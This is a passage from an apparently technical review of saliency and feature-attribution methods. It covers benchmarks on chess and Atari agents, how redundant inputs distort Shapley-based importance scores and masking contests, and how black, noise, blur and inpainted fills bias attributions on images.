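| LIME | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GradientShap | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Occlusion scores a pawn by removing it and measuring the change in the network's evaluation. This gives it an advantage in the first column, because the test almost repeats the method. Shapley value sampling was best at finding a dispensable pawn. Removing its lowest-ranked pawn raised the win rate, possibly because extra pawns can force a player into harmful moves.

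A second test started from positions with a slight advantage and removed the player's pawns one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked. LIME and Shapley value sampling preserved the win rate longest, while occlusion and the gradient did clearly worse. Redundancy between pawns would explain why occlusion fell from first place to the bottom group. If two pawns serve the same purpose, removing either one alone matters little, so a method that removes only one at a time may rank both low, and the test then removes both.

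Pálsson also checked how highly each method scored the winning pawn four turns before the game ended. LIME and Shapley value sampling again did best. This test does not alter the board, but it assumes the network already relied on that pawn.

The dissertation's chess part applies the same principle to concepts, such as having an extra queen. Pálsson trained versions of Stockfish's network with and without positions that contain a concept, and used the loss in playing strength to measure the concept's importance. Researchers commonly look for concepts by training a small model, called a probe, to detect them in a network's activations. The best probe's accuracy correlated with importance at 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Pálsson instead used the drop in probe accuracy between the normal network and the one trained without the concept. Both correlations are based on only a handful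 of concepts. The Sudoku part changes a solver's search so that it prioritizes steps people can follow easily, and does not test saliency maps.

### Atari: pixels instead of pieces

Agents that play games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, typically receive the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, compared with the 42 fields of a Connect Four board. Most of these numbers are redundant, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object and much of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next.

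Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five saliency methods on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. (Tobias Huber is not the Huber of the Connect Four paper.) They objected that SARFA's chess dataset measures how well saliency maps agree with human reasoning, and wanted to test how faithful the maps are to the agent. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every joystick action and choose the action with the highest estimate.

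Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' method, which blurs parts of the screen, produced maps that hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. This method measures changes in all the outputs together, and when Huber and colleagues made it measure only the chosen action, its dependence on the output layer rose sharply. Passing this test rules out one kind of failure but doesn't show that a map is faithful.

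The second test started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map scored highest. The faster the network's output for the original action recovered, the better the map was judged to be. But a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than the others. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 50, 48 and 46, and covering the score display lowers them to 30, 28 and 26. The best action's Q-value has fallen by 40 per cent, but the choice between the actions hasn't changed.

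Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test once with the Q-value and once with the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the situation. If that value is the average over the three actions, the best action's advantage is 2 both before and after. They also compared covering the screen with black and with random noise. The table shows the average results over 1,000 Pac-Man states, and higher is better.

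| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | -0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | -0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | -0.01 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | -0.03 |
| LIME (SLIC, one of three variants) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | -0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | -0.22 |

With black covering, occlusion is best for the Q-value, and SARFA is best for the advantage, as expected of a method designed to explain a choice. With noise, both do worse than a random map on the advantage, largely because both had used black to compute their maps. When occlusion used grey instead, its Q-value result with noise rose to 2.98, but its results with black dropped to about the level of a random map.

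The ranking depends heavily on whether the method and the test cover pixels in the same way. The DQN agents had never learned what a covered pixel means, so their outputs on such screens are partly arbitrary. PI-50 was trained with hidden colours to prevent this.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, change the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen, which avoids covering pixels. Of the 46 claims about agents' behaviour they found in 11 papers that used saliency maps, only three came with further experimental evidence.

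Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. When the researchers moved them, the highlight became weaker or stronger depending on the tunnel's location. This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but the map may have been right, since the network could have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place.

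Saliency maps did worse in Atrey and colleagues' experiment with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, but they gave little indication of which changes would hurt its performance. Some of the altered screens were also unfamiliar to the agent, because the score doesn't count down in normal play.

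Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reward more systematically. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels and compared agents trained with four algorithms. In Breakout, DQN and a related algorithm gave about 60 per cent of the saliency to the bricks, while PPO and A2C gave them about 20 per cent. Changing the bricks' colour destroyed the performance of the first two but barely affected the other two. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four. The result supports the maps at the level of whole objects, but it doesn't show whether one pixel deserves a higher score than its neighbour.

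The same team found redundant inputs in a task where a simulated arm presses coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent could find them from its joint angles and paid little visual attention to them. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more saliency, but they also performed far worse, so the groups differed in skill as well as in what they relied on.

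An even stricter check requires a system whose workings are fully known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console so that researchers can compute gradients through it, and their version exactly reproduced all 64 games they tested. In Space Invaders, the plain gradient from the screen to the joystick is zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number and no gradient passes through it. So far, they have studied only the console, without a trained agent, and haven't ranked attribution methods.

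### Players that see part of the screen

None of these Atari studies has a counterpart to PI-50, but agents can learn to play from incomplete screens. In *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021) trained a DQN agent to play Pong, a simple table tennis game, while seeing only a third of the screen. At each step, the network chose how to move the paddle and which third to view next. It first learned the game with the full screen, reached the maximum score of 21, and then adapted to the partial view with little loss in performance.

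With the screen divided into three fixed vertical strips, the agent chose the right-hand strip, which contains its own paddle, 1,035 times out of 1,930. These counts of the agent's own choices resemble a coarse saliency map. But the strips are far simpler than the masks an attribution method would produce, and the team didn't compare the agent's choices with random ones.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to comparing masks directly. They trained a network to find the parts of the screen that predict a human player's next action, and used its masks to limit what agents could see in six Atari games. With an average of 16 per cent of the mask active, the agents scored about as well as agents with a full view. They did significantly better than agents whose masks followed human gaze or showed the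 opposite regions.

Reward can therefore still distinguish good masks from bad ones when the input is a screen. However, Krauss and Yairi applied the masks to a 21 by 21 grid of encoded features, each summarising a patch of pixels. The agents also learned with their masks in place, so the scores measure how useful each mask is for learning a game, whereas the Connect Four tournament tests explanations of one fixed network.

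A similar tournament on Atari would need a single agent that can play under any mask. The game's score would still decide the winner, but training the agent by hiding random pixels would work even less well than it does for photographs, because the agent could fill gaps from the other three frames as well as from neighbouring pixels. Hiding half the colours at random severely hurt play in Connect Four, but an agent playing Pong lost little when two-thirds of the screen was missing, which leaves much less room for a well-chosen mask to improve the score.

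## What redundancy does to importance scores and to the contest

Suppose an input contains *n* copies of one signal, and a model answers correctly whenever it receives at least one of them. Then *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* contains at least one copy and 0 otherwise. Only the first copy revealed raises *v* from 0 to 1. Each copy comes first in 1/*n* of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/*n*. That is 0.1 for ten copies and 0.001 for a thousand, although the signal alone decides the answer in both cases.

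Other measures of importance give different scores. Removing any one copy changes nothing, so occlusion gives every copy a score of 0. A method that tests each feature by itself gives every copy a score of 1. There are also *n* minimal sufficient sets, each containing a single copy, and *v* has the same value for all of them, so it can't be used to choose among them.

Copies also make the contest less informative. Suppose a random masker shows each feature independently with probability 1/2. If only one feature carries the signal, the masker hides it half the time. If ten features carry copies of the signal, the masker hides all ten with probability (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about once in a thousand masks. A perfect masker always shows the signal, so its advantage over the random one shrinks from 50 percentage points to 0.1.

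No tournament of reasonable length could detect that. For example, in a game that depends on one decision, a player might win 70 per cent of the time with the signal and 30 per cent without it. With one copy of the signal, the perfect masker's player wins 70 per cent of games and the random masker's player wins 50 per cent, a gap that is easy to detect in 1,000 games. With ten copies, the random masker's player wins 69.96 per cent. Each masker would have to play about 11 million games before the gap reached twice its standard error.

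### Good scores, bad masks

Ten copies of one signal leave nothing to choose between, so a more interesting game needs a second signal. Let there be eleven features, A and ten copies of B:

$$v(S) = 0.4\cdot[\text{S contains A}] + 0.6\cdot[\text{S contains a copy of B}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Because *v* is a sum of two games, the Shapley values can be computed for each game separately. A gets 0.4, and the copies of B split 0.6 equally, so each gets 0.06. If the mask may show only one feature, the Shapley ranking selects A and scores 0.4, although any copy of B would have scored 0.6.

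Ranking features by what each is worth by itself has the opposite problem. Each copy of B is worth 0.6 and A is worth 0.4, so all ten copies rank above A. This ranking puts the right feature first, but its first ten features together still earn only 0.6, while A and one copy of B would earn 1.0.

| Features shown | Best possible mask | Shapley ranking | Ranking by value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
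| 2 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Shapley ranking recovers at two features only because A has no copies. If A came in two copies, each would get a Shapley value of 0.2, still far above 0.06. A two-feature mask would then show A twice and score 0.4 instead of 1.0.

No formula can solve this if it gives interchangeable features equal scores, which is one of the four conditions that define the Shapley value. All the copies of B then have the same score. If A scores higher, the mask with one feature is wrong. If A scores lower, the mask with two features shows B twice. If they score the same, the choice between them is random, so a mask of either size is sometimes wrong.

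A masker can do better by choosing features one at a time and recalculating what each remaining feature would add after each choice. It first takes a copy of B. A would then add 0.4 and the other copies of B nothing, so it takes A next. But the resulting order puts one copy of B first and the other identical copies last, so it is useless for judging how important each copy is. Choosing step by step also fails when features work only in combination, as with the toy cat, where neither the snout nor an ear has any effect alone.

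These problems would not arise if every feature made a fixed contribution to the total. Each feature's Shapley value would then equal its contribution, and the *k* highest-scoring features would always form the best set of *k*. But the contest scores sets of features, while an attribution method scores features individually, and when features are redundant, the highest-scoring ones may not form the best set. A method can therefore describe every feature correctly and still lose to one that searches for a good set, as Frank-Wolfe does in Connect Four.

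Tests that hide the top-ranked features can reverse the result of tests that show them. If the test hides one feature, *v* drops to 0.6 under the Shapley ranking, which puts A first, but stays at 1.0 under the ranking by value alone, which puts a copy of B first. The Shapley ranking therefore wins this test, although it loses when the mask shows one feature. With ten features instead of one, both outcomes are reversed.

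### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value divides the credit for a signal among its copies. This seems fair, but the division depends on how many features the analyst counts. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work out what happens when a model has two features, A and B, and someone adds a third, C, that always equals B. Writing Δ(A, *S*) for what A adds to the set *S*, they find:

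$$\text{without C: } \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A,B) \qquad \text{with C: } \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A,B)$$

The copy gives B's information two chances to arrive before A, so A's score changes even though A was not copied. In the toy cat example, when the two ears are separate patches, the snout gets 2/3 and each ear gets 1/6. If the analyst treats the ears as one patch, the snout gets 1/2 and the combined patch gets the other 1/2. The classifier and the photograph are the same in both cases. This is a practical problem for images, because the choice between scoring pixels, small patches or large patches is largely a matter of convenience.

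Adding up the scores of all the copies helps only if the signals don't interact. In the game with A and ten copies of B, the copies' scores add up to 0.6 and A gets 0.4, and these totals would be the same with any number of copies. But for the toy cat, the two ears' scores add up to 1/3, while the ears get 1/2 when they are treated as a single patch. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected attribute and C is a harmless one that coincides with it, two auditors of the same model can give B different scores, depending on whether they count C as a feature.

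Kumar and colleagues also discuss asymmetric Shapley values, a remedy that averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If B causes C, B always comes first and C gets zero. They write that A and B would then keep the scores they had without C, but this is incorrect if all permitted orders count equally. If the left ear has to come before the right one, three orders remain. The snout changes the answer in two of them and the left ear in one, so the snout still gets 2/3. The remedy also requires causal knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues see as a significant limitation. It doesn't apply to the cat's ears, because neither ear causes the other.

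Their other objection is that people may not want credit divided at all. In an example they quote, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. But this example has the same structure as the toy cat, so the Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The objection still applies to the 1/6, which has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to know whether a mutation made a difference.

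### Full credit, group credit or none

Dividing the credit is especially awkward for a scientist who measures the same thing in several ways. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that occurs if *f*<sub>1</sub> is true and at least one of *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> is true. They define the value *v*(*S*) of a set of features *S* as its mutual information with the outcome, which is how much knowing *S* reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for *f*<sub>1</sub> and 0.15 for each of the others. If three more copies of *f*<sub>1</sub> are added, each of its four versions gets 0.15, while *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> rise to 0.18 each and become the most important features. Similarly, a researcher who suspects one biological mechanism, and so measures many proteins related to it, would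 make each of them look less important.

Their alternative, called MCI, gives each feature the largest contribution it makes to any set:

$$I(f) = \max_{S}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{f\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three axioms. A feature's score must be at least what the feature adds when all the others are already present. Removing other features must never raise its score. The score must also be the smallest that satisfies these two requirements. MCI is the only function that meets all three axioms, and it is invariant under duplication, so adding or removing a copy leaves every other score unchanged. In the example, *f*<sub>1</sub> gets 0.75 and the others get 0.25 each, however many copies there are. However, the scores no longer add up to the information that all the features provide together, which is 0.95 bits. Even without copies, they sum to 1.25.

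In the game with A and ten copies of B, MCI gives each copy 0.6 and A 0.4. These scores rank the features by the value each has alone, so choosing the top-scoring features fills the mask with copies of B. A score that treats duplicates fairly can therefore be a poor way to choose a mask.

Catav and colleagues distinguish a scientist, who wants to know which genes are related to a disease, from an engineer, who wants to know which genes a particular model uses. They designed MCI for the scientist, whereas a saliency map is a tool for the engineer. If two genes carry the same information, the scientist should treat them as equally important, but the engineer should care only about the one the model uses.

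Taking a maximum also tends to inflate importance scores, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) tested MCI on data where *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> was nearly a duplicate of *x*<sub>1</sub>, and *x*<sub>4</sub> was unrelated to *y*. MCI handled the duplicate reasonably well but also gave some importance to *x*<sub>4</sub>, which this inflation would explain. The inflation would be worse with a network whose outputs are partly arbitrary on nearly empty inputs, like PI-100 in Connect Four.

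ExCIR, a more recent score, also gives full credit to duplicates. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, measure how consistently a feature moves in the same direction as the model's output. For each data point, they multiply the feature's deviation from its typical value by the output's deviation. If *N* is the sum of these products and *D* the sum of their absolute values, the score is

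$$\text{CIR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N}{D}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the two quantities it compares always move together, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and 1/2 if neither direction prevails. In the test, two collinear features each scored 0.8010. Adding redundant features did not change the ranking, as one would expect of a score computed separately for each feature.

The same paper proposes BlockCIR, which pools the products of a whole group and gives the group one score. A masker that treated the ten copies of B as a block, and showed one member of each block, would find the best pair of features immediately. But someone has to supply the groups or find them by clustering. Correlation could group neighbouring pixels, but it may not group a cat's face with its tail, which look nothing alike even if either is enough to identify the animal.

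Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that ExCIR can over-credit one member of a tight cluster, that confounding distorts its ranking, and that it fails on nonlinear relationships. They treat a score of 0.0046 for a sinusoidal relationship as a failure to detect it. But under their formula, a score near zero means that the feature and the output nearly always move in opposite directions, and an undetected relationship should score about 1/2.

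A third policy is to credit a feature only for what its neighbours don't already provide. In *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), the score compares two quantities. *U* is the information that a feature adds about the model's output once a small set of strongly related features is known, and *J* is the information in the feature and that set together:

$$C = \frac{2U}{U+J}$$

A feature scores zero if its neighbours contain the same information, so two exact copies in each other's neighbourhoods both score zero. The paper notes that statistics alone can't determine which is the original. This is a problem for a masker, because the copies of B would get the same score as thousands of irrelevant pixels, and the mask might never show B. The ratio can also overrate weak features, because a feature with very little information still scores 1 if its neighbours have none.

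Sengupta and colleagues tested the method on simulated household electricity use, with four original inputs and up to 40 noisy copies of one of them. The table shows roughly how many of the six pairs of original inputs changed order, calculated from the paper's rank correlations. MI is the mutual information between a single feature and the output, and PCIR is a version of the team's earlier score.

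| Copies added | MCIR | MI | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

A random reordering would swap three pairs on average, so MCIR was the most stable method with ten or more copies. However, a feature's MI depends only on that feature and the model's output, so adding copies of another feature can't change it unless the output or the quality of the estimates also changes. MI's instability therefore suggests that the test measured more than how each score treats duplicates.

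Another experiment compares MCIR with Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the model's output among its inputs. Shapley effects assigned 66 per cent of the credit to proxies, compared with 1 per cent for MCIR, and ranked an average of 1.5 of the simulation's four core features in the top four, compared with 3.3 for MCIR. Yet removing features in either order damaged the model's predictions about equally quickly, with scores of 0.68 for Shapley effects and 0.66 for MCIR and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The model could therefore be relying on the proxies, even if crediting them looks wrong to someone who knows how the data arose.

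The paper describes its results on real data as mixed. Two ways of estimating the information agreed only moderately about the top ten features, so the choice of estimator also matters. On images, the team tested MCIR on a network's internal representations, not on pixels. A basic obstacle for MCI, ExCIR and MCIR is that they each produce one score per feature for an entire dataset, while a masker needs scores for a single photograph, in which the cat could be anywhere.

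### Several explanations instead of one

If an image contains several sufficient sets, one could list them all, and logicians who study explanations define importance from such a list. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. It proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. By this definition all ten copies of B are relevant, and so is A if the aim is to preserve the full value of 1.0. The definition doesn't rank the relevant features, so choosing which of them to include in a mask of limited size requires another rule.

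Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such sets in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and looked for minimal groups of patches that kept a VGG network's confidence at 90 per cent or more of its original level when the rest of the image was blacked out or heavily blurred. They started with promising patches, added one patch at a time and kept the best combinations.

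At most ten patches, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80 per cent of the images. Ten patches chosen with Grad-CAM or I-GOS, which each produce a single heatmap, were enough for only about half of the images. Searching for sets of patches can therefore beat ranking single regions on real photographs as well as in a toy game. Part of the search's advantage comes from directly optimising the network's confidence, including its confidence in unfamiliar, mostly blank pictures.

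The number of separate explanations per image is less certain. The paper reports an average of 1.87 groups with no patch in common, and 4.51 if two groups may share one patch. These averages don't fit its breakdown by image, which lists 79 per cent of images with just one group, 15 per cent with two and 3 per cent with three or four. The few remaining images can't raise the average to 1.87. The breakdown supports the more cautious claim that at least 18 per cent of the images have two or more entirely separate explanations, or at least 31 per cent if groups may share a patch. Both figures are lower bounds because the search doesn't find every group.

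Shitole and colleagues present the groups as a graph that also shows how much confidence the network loses when a patch is covered. In one study, 100 participants saw two versions of an image with different parts covered and had to choose the one that the network would classify with more confidence. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the graphs raised accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent, while single heatmaps lowered it slightly, though not significantly. This is good evidence that a single map leaves out something people need to predict a network's behaviour. However, the task suited the graphs, because they show the effect of covering patches.

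### How redundant photographs are

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the search to single pixels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and repeatedly masked the pixels whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5 per cent were left, about 51 of 1,024. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet18.

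| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| Random 80% of pixels | Random 80% of pixels | 94.2% |

The chosen pixels preserve nearly all of the accuracy, although four people classified such images correctly only 19 per cent of the time. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class where a person would recognise nothing. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of the image to reach 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were often near the border. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included the bamboo.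 The surroundings can therefore duplicate the evidence in the object.

A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the pixel subsets chosen for the first. The photographs may contain many alternative sets of evidence, with each network learning to use different ones, or the search may exploit the way one particular network responds to blacked-out images. Against the second explanation, Carter and colleagues point out that new networks, even ones with a different architecture, learn to classify the subsets almost perfectly. The subsets therefore contain a usable signal, but some of it may lie in which pixels the search kept rather than in their colours.

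The rows with random pixels matter more for the contest. The network trained on complete images had never seen masked ones, and its 10.1 per cent accuracy on random masks is what guessing would achieve. Its 85-point gap between good and random masks is therefore weak evidence against the claim that redundancy makes random masks nearly as good. Training on random masks raises the accuracy to 51.3 per cent and cuts the gap to 44 points. Even this probably understates what random pixels can do, because the team trained these networks without the usual data augmentation. When only a fifth of the pixels are missing, a network trained for it loses about one point.

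Masked autoencoders, networks that learn by reconstructing the hidden parts of their input, provide similar evidence. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches, hid a random selection and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels. The network learned the most useful representations when they hid about 75 per cent of the patches. BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, is typically trained with only 15 per cent of its text hidden. He and colleagues attribute the difference to "heavy spatial redundancy" in images, which lets a network reconstruct a missing patch from its neighbours without understanding the scene. The task therefore teaches the network little unless most of the neighbours are missing too.

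The best masking ratio is an indirect measure of redundancy. It is the ratio at which a network learns most from reconstructing pixels, a task that does not require naming the object. The best ratio also depends on how one uses the network afterwards. When He and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of the learned representations, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 73.5 per cent as they increased the ratio up to the best value. When they continued to train the whole network, any ratio from 40 to 80 per cent worked well.

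Results on video support their explanation. Consecutive frames are even more alike than neighbouring patches, and *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) found that the best masking ratio for video was 90 per cent. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) still gives the same reason for masking images more heavily than text. The pixel and patch counts, however, come from convolutional networks of 2020 or earlier, and a newer network might need more or less of the picture.

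### The information-performance curve of a redundant input

Wäldchen and colleagues could let their maskers hide half of the colours because hiding a random half already hurt the player badly. When a signal has *n* copies, the useful range is at higher levels of hiding. If a random mask hides each feature with probability *h*, it shows at least one copy with probability 1 − *h*<sup>*n*</sup>. A perfect mask shows the signal as long as it may show any feature at all, so it is more likely than the random mask to show the signal by *h*<sup>*n*</sup>.

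| Share hidden | Random mask shows a lone signal | Random mask shows one of 10 copies | Random mask shows one of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The curve for random masks stays flat for most of its length, then drops steeply at the end. For the gap to reach 50 percentage points, the mask has to hide 93 per cent of the features if there are ten copies and 99.3 per cent if there are a hundred.

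The CIFAR-10 results roughly follow this pattern. With 95 per cent of the pixels hidden at random, the retrained ResNet18 kept 48 per cent of its advantage over guessing, which is what about 13 copies would produce. But with 13 copies, losing a fifth of the pixels would do no harm, whereas the network lost a percentage point, so some of the evidence in a photograph is evidently less redundant than the rest.

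The model with copies is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a single feature is enough. Many of the sufficient groups in Shitole and colleagues' study have several patches, and a random mask has to show all of them. If a mask shows 25 of the 49 patches, it includes a given group of ten only about once in 2,500 masks. By that measure, a mask chosen to include the group would have a very large advantage over a random one, even when both show about half the patches. But the VGG network was trained only on complete photographs, and it may have needed so many patches because the blank areas disrupted its predictions. A player trained on partial images would probably need fewer, as the retrained networks did on CIFAR-10.

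Hiding larger connected areas can remove more information without hiding more of the picture. Kaiming He and colleagues compared hiding scattered patches with hiding large blocks, covering 75 per cent of the image in both cases. Blocks were harder to reconstruct, and a simple classifier on top of the learned representations reached 63.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.5 per cent for scattered patches. Blocks remove the nearby patches that the network could use to fill a gap. They do little to remove redundant clues such as a second ear or a panda's bamboo, which may be far from the hidden area.

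A contest on images would therefore have to hide most of the picture, which raises the same problem as PI-100, whose moves were close to random on many boards with few visible colours. If an image player behaves the same way, its answers are least reliable on the part of the curve where good and bad masks differ most.

The order of the methods may also change as more features are shown, although it didn't in Connect Four. In the game with A and ten copies of B, the ranking by value alone wins with one visible feature and the Shapley ranking wins with two. If the same happens with photographs, a contest that shows 1 per cent of the pixels and one that shows 10 per cent could have different winners, even with the same network and the same saliency maps.

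## Giving a model a meaningful partial image

A contest on photographs would have to hide most of each picture, so its result would depend heavily on how the network handles the hidden parts. In Connect Four, a hidden colour is encoded as zeros in all three grids, a combination that never occurs on a fully visible board. A photograph has no spare code for a hidden pixel, because every combination of red, green and blue values is a colour that a real photograph might contain.

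A fourth number per pixel could mark which pixels are hidden, but a network trained on three color values per pixel has no input for it. Most methods therefore fill the hidden pixels with other color values.

### The average over everything that fits

Let *x* be the photograph, *f* the network's output for one class, and *y* a random photograph from the same source. The on-manifold characteristic function is then the conditional expectation

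$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(y) \mid y_S = x_S\bigr]$$

If the visible pixels show a dog's head, the average covers pictures in which the head continues into various plausible bodies and backgrounds. Nobody can compute it directly, because even a huge collection rarely contains two photographs that agree on a few hundred pixels. Two common shortcuts are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{noise}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

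The first method fills in the hidden pixels from a fixed baseline picture *b*, such as plain grey or a blurred copy of *x*. The second fills them in with random pixels *z*, drawn independently of the visible ones. Both take little compute, but the resulting pictures are usually off-manifold.

### Black, grey, blur and noise

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how such pictures affect ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs. When half of each picture was blacked out at random, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the network's wrong answers had little relation to its prediction for the full picture.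 Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

The bias also affects attribution methods that cover parts of the picture. The same team computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these regions agreed little more than those from random explanations would.

In medicine, the bias can produce a wrong diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible, the label changes to "healthy". An attribution method would therefore score the irrelevant parts as support for the "tumour" label.

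A blurred fill looks more natural, but it still contains the coarse shapes and colours of what it is meant to hide. Noise removes these but creates another problem, which explains the bird's head mentioned earlier. The optimisers searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the model's answer at "bird" when noise replaces the rest. Because the noise doesn't depend on the visible pixels, the outline of the mask stands out against it. The optimisers could therefore draw a head by choosing dark pixels in the right shape. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that conditional filling would prevent this, since it would probably surround the dark pixels with more dark pixels and the outline would vanish.

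### Inpainting

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a gap with content that fits its surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses one to approximate the conditional expectation. Its method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying visible. FIDO draws masks from these probabilities, inpaints the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities to find a small visible region that keeps the original answer. The final probabilities are the saliency map. One picture takes about a minute on a single GPU.

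Chang and colleagues compared three simple fills (the average colour, blur and random colours) with three that use the surrounding pixels. The simple fills produced more scattered saliency maps. To estimate artefacts, the team measured how much of each map lay outside the box around the labelled object in 1,971 ImageNet photographs. This measure is rough because classifiers can rely on the background. Maps made with the strongest inpainter had the least outside the box.

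Another test measured how many pixels had to be replaced, in order of their scores, to lower the classifier's confidence. The strongest inpainter filled in the replaced pixels, which gave an advantage to the maps made with that inpainter. Maps made with the other two context-based fills had no such advantage and still beat those made with the simple fills.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) built an inpainter into three existing attribution methods. All three became more accurate on localisation and deletion tests and less sensitive to their settings. The results held on both ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

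The weak point is the inpainter. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that no existing approach bounds the error of a generative model used this way. If the inpainter tends to put grass around dogs, the saliency map will include the classifier's response to grass that was never in the photograph.

### When the inpainter puts the answer back

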